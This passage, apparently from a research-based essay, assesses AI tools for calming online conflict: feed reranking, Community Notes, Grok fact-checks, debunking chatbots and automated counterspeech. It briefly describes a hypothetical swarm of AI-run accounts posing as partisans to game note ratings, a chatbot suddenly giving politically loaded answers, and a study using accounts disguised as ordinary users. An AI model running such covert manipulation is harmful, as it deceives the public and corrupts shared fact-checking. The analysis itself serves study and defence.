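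It would also give the platform more power. The same experiment showed that seeing more hostile posts made people colder, and whoever controls the ranking can produce that effect by reversing the order. Users can at least remove a browser tool they installed.

### Rewarding approval from both camps

Piccardi's extension ranked posts by using a language model to classify which ones were hostile. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

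The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that slant can't explain, and it determines whether the note appears.

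Suppose 70% of raters in the town belong to one camp (f_u = 1) and 30% to the other (f_u = −1), μ is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. Everyone in the larger camp approves of one note and nobody in the smaller camp does, so it has 70% approval. The formula attributes the split between the camps to slant, so the note's i_n is 0. Another note is approved by 65% of each camp. Its total approval is lower, but its i_n is 0.15, so it ranks higher.

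Community Notes seem to slow the spread of the posts they correct. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which spread fell by 62%. But notes come late. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours on posts that users had asked X's chatbot about. If 80% of a post's reposts come before the note, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%.

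AI could speed this up. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the daily number of notes rated helpful has since risen by 86%. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed. Human raters still decide which notes appear. The 2025 proposal *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* defends this arrangement by basing the system's legitimacy on raters with diverse views, whether a person or an AI wrote the note.

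An independent test supports the quality of AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The difference was similar among raters on the left but nearly zero among those on the right. Even so, a smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes). AI writers got access to posts later, so their notes collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalizes.

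A shortage of ratings may come to limit how many notes appear. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still undecided had fewer. A model can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, which is why X restricts how many each AI writer may submit.

A more basic limit on using Community Notes to reduce conflict is that it can't publicly confirm that a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that contributors had written 2,981 notes supporting posts whose accuracy users had questioned, although X has no way to display such notes publicly. True posts saying that most people in the other camp reject violence are among the best material for people trying to calm a conflict, but X couldn't show a supporting note on such a post, however many residents doubted it.

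To use the rating system to inflame conflict, an attacker would need accounts that appear to belong to both camps. A swarm of AI-run accounts might manage this by rating notes like ordinary partisans for months and then approving the same misleading note. This is harder than flooding a feed with angry posts, and the danger is hypothetical so far.

It's also unclear how much bridging reduces hostility. The studies of notes measured how far misleading posts spread, and a note can correct a post without improving anyone's opinion of the other side. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, two other algorithms had clearer effects on polarization than the one that favored posts both parties would value.

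### Asking Grok whether a post is true

X users who don't want to wait for a note can tag Grok in a reply and ask it to check a post. Bobek and colleagues found that its median response time was 2.7 minutes. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, between February and September 2025.

Few people see the answers, though. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes or reposts, and that 76.8% of users in their sample had asked only once. A fact-check in a reply thread mostly informs the person who requested it, while the original post keeps circulating.

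The checks are about as reliable as those of professional fact-checkers, who often disagree with one another. Renault and colleagues found that, on 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite later rates from the same project, 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the professionals, based on 188 posts. Many of the posts were hard to classify, so Grok's disagreement with the professionals doesn't mean that it misjudges four posts in ten.

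Fact-checking mistakes matter most in a crisis. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented incorrect checks by Grok in the first days of that war, when one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views. The need for accurate checks has grown since. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes far more manipulated content, reaching far more people, in the 2026 war with Iran than in earlier conflicts.

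Unlike Community Notes, Grok can confirm that a post is true. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. These are Grok's own verdicts, but Perplexity agreed with about 80% or more in samples of both its true and false verdicts. People who doubt an accurate report about their opponents can therefore ask a chatbot and get an answer that Community Notes would never display.

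Whether people accept an AI fact-check may depend on which chatbot wrote it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with checks from Perplexity. On X, the people asking Grok were more often Republicans and those asking Perplexity more often Democrats.

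Chatbots may help people judge headlines even when they don't share the chatbot's politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested chatbots with a deliberate left or right slant on 705 Americans. Even politically distant chatbots lowered people's trust in false headlines and raised it in true ones. They were less effective only at building trust in true headlines that also came from the other political side. Unfortunately, those headlines are the most likely to improve someone's view of their opponents.

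In the same experiments, people also changed their minds when the chatbot's verdict was wrong, so an opponent could exploit the habit of asking chatbots to check claims. Grok's claims about South Africa in 2025 showed that a chatbot on a major platform can suddenly start giving politically loaded answers. People who had learned to trust its checks would be the most exposed.

Grok's fast fact-checks may also be weakening Community Notes, which works more slowly. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou which found that, in the three months after Grok's launch, Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes and ratings than projected without Grok. AI writers can make up for the lost notes, but they can't replace the people who rated them.

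### Debunking chatbots open to the public

A debunking conversation changes beliefs more, and for longer, than most of these measures, but only if believers take part. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 experiments thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to engage.

Early experience with DebunkBot, a public version of the chatbot, fits that expectation. *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), a post on a personal blog, found that DebunkBot's visitors came from the part of the population least associated with conspiracy thinking. The researchers have suggested offering the chatbot to people who search for terms related to a conspiracy theory. This would reach people when they are already curious, but it would need a search engine's cooperation.

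The best field evidence on uptake comes from a study of hostile people rather than conspiracy believers. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited users to talk to a chatbot after moderators had removed their comments as toxic. Depending on the user's group, the chatbot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged users to reflect on what they had done.

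About 12% responded, far more than the 1% who answered Chen's advertisement, perhaps because the invitation concerned something the person had just done. About a fifth of the conversations included some hostility, and about a fifth of participants reflected on their behavior, some of them expressing remorse. But over the next month, the chatbots had no significant effect on how toxic participants' comments were, compared with a control group that had also agreed to take part.

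That result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The experiment split 893 people among a control group and five versions of the chatbot, about 150 per group if the groups were equal, and it used models that are now old. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on what people say in a chat. People with a more hostile history were also less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbot may have done best with those who needed it least.

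An opponent can make a debunking chatbot less persuasive by warning people that it is biased, without answering any of its arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held misconceptions about economic policy. ChatGPT persuaded people across party lines, but less so when they had first read a warning that its training data favored the other party. A group trying to inflame a conflict could run that warning as an advertisement, so a group trying to calm it would do better to have a sponsor from each side vouch for the chatbot first.

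### Automated replies to hateful posts

Counterspeech, which means replying to hateful posts, doesn't require the people who wrote them to accept an invitation. Writing a thoughtful reply to every such post would exhaust human volunteers, so the work seems well suited to AI.

The main field test, reported in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024), had discouraging results. In the summer of 2024, the researchers followed 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content. Some received a stock reply that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to their reputation. For others, Meta's Llama 3 model wrote a reply to their particular post, using one of the same two approaches. A control group received no reply.

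Over the next two weeks, users who got the stock warning posted 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group, which averaged about nine. The AI-written warnings had no significant effect. Users who got an AI-written appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their original post.

The evidence that AI replies do harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes, and only two of the twelve differences were statistically significant, one good and one bad. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The stock appeals to empathy also reduced deletions by 2.6 points, just short of significance, so the problem may be the appeal to empathy rather than the use of AI. The failure to find a benefit from AI is more convincing, at least for a single reply from a 2024 model.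 *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about tailored replies.

Replies may influence the readers of a hateful post more than its author. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 GPT-4 replies under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Tweets that gained at least ten views after the reply received 23% fewer likes per view than similar tweets without a reply. But this was the only one of four results that was statistically significant. Among tweets with at least 100 new views, where more people could have read the reply, the difference was only 8% and could easily be chance.

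Human reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 wrote, 238 of them because the original tweet wasn't hateful. Without the reviewers, nearly one reply in five would have scolded someone who had done nothing wrong, which could have started quarrels.

A later campaign tried to reach people before they posted. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had engaged with ethnic hate. For 20 weeks, half were eligible to see ads with a short video of Nigerian celebrities. AI detected the hateful posts but didn't write the message. Hateful posting fell by 2.5% in this group, and by an estimated 5.5% among the people the ads reached. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months.

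The effect lasted unusually long for a calming message, but it may not reflect a change in attitudes. The treated group's total posting fell by 4.6%, so the campaign may simply have led people to post less. The campaign also had no significant effect on the more hateful half of the users.

However, the treatment seems to have reduced the audience of hateful accounts. Accounts whose usual reposters included more people from the treated group lost more of their hateful reposts. Extrapolating from this pattern, Jahani and colleagues estimate an average reduction of about 53% for 400 widely reposted accounts. If that estimate holds up, the calming team could spend less effort on the angriest residents and more on the moderate ones who share their posts.

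### If inflaming has the advantage

The calming team can spend its money on conversations of its own or on stopping the inflaming team's messages. Which is better depends on the balance between the two teams, written here as B. If the inflaming team raises hostility by I, calming conversations lower it by I / B. A filter that stops a share b of the inflaming effect lowers it by b × I. The filter is therefore better when

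b > 1 / B

In the earlier scenario where an accusation had a lasting effect and warmth faded, B was 2.8, so a filter would have to stop more than 36% of the inflaming effect to do more good than conversation. When debunking had the lasting effect and anger faded, B was 0.32, and even a perfect filter would do less good than conversation. The case for acting on sources and channels therefore gets stronger as the advantage of inflaming grows.

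| Defense | Where it acts | If inflaming has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse to mislead | Source | Still works, unless people switch models |
| Platform-wide reranking | Channel | Still works, with a small measured effect |
| Notes that both camps approve | Channel | Still works if notes arrive early |
| AI fact-checks on request | Individual | Helps the person who asks, reaches few others |
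| Debunking chatbots | Individual | Competitive only against specific false claims |
| Replies to hateful posts | Individual | No reliable benefit to build on |

When inflaming has the advantage, calming conversations can still be worth having, even though equal effort won't restore calm. If the inflaming team raises hostility in a town by six points and the calming team can lower it by only two, the town is better off with a rise of four points than a rise of six.

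A platform also doesn't have to make the choice in the formula, because changing its ranking costs it little and takes nothing from the calming team's budget. The most defensible plan is to have developers and platforms restrict deception and demote calls for violence now, and to offer debunking to people who are already asking questions. Mass campaigns of automated replies should wait for better results. This plan would do some good whichever side has the advantage, as long as the restrictions are narrow enough not to silence legitimate complaints.

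### Objections to persuading people toward calm

A campaign to reduce conflict can wrong people even when it works. Bär and colleagues made their accounts look like those of ordinary users, and told people about the experiment only after it ended. They argued that users had consented to public replies by accepting X's terms of service. But consent to public replies isn't consent to a covert experiment. Foote and colleagues asked for consent first, and 12% of the people they contacted responded.

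Hiding that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive, as Chen's experiment with a chatbot posing as a human showed. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, scheduled to apply from August 2026, will also require companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

It is harder to settle who should decide what counts as calm. A company that demotes "divisive" posts can easily demote criticism of itself. Bridging handles this problem better than most methods because it takes the decision away from the company and requires both camps to agree. But the camps can agree at somebody else's expense. If both are content to close the only school with a wheelchair ramp, a post by a disabled pupil's parents may win approval from neither, and the ranking system will classify their complaint as unhelpful.

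Some anger is also justified. A system that demotes moral outrage could hide the true report about the diverted repair money. According to Stanford, the attitudes Piccardi's tool looked for include advocating extreme measures against the other party, but also rejecting any bipartisan cooperation. A resident might have good reason not to cooperate with people who took the money.

One reply is that the tool demoted a post only if it expressed several of these attitudes at once, so it did not demote posts that were merely angry. A platform could be more cautious by demoting only threats and calls for violence. It would lose some of the calming effect but would not demote the report about the money. Publishing the rules and letting users turn the ranking off would also help, though the angriest users might be the first to turn it off.

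Finally, the same tools can be used to reduce conflict or to inflame it. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* warns that methods for tailoring replies to a person's posting history could also produce manipulative political persuasion at scale. For real-world use, it recommends safeguards including disclosure of AI involvement, human review, limits on profiling, and a way for users and communities to opt out.

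Those safeguards bind only people who accept them, so it matters how easily somebody else could copy or reverse a tool. Each GPT-4 reply cost Podolak's team about five cents, and a team that wanted to inflame conflict could copy the method by changing the instructions. To reverse a platform's ranking, that team would have to control the platform. Ranking is therefore harder for outsiders to abuse, but much more dangerous if the platform's owner wants to inflame people, so outside researchers need enough access to notice when the order of the feed changes.
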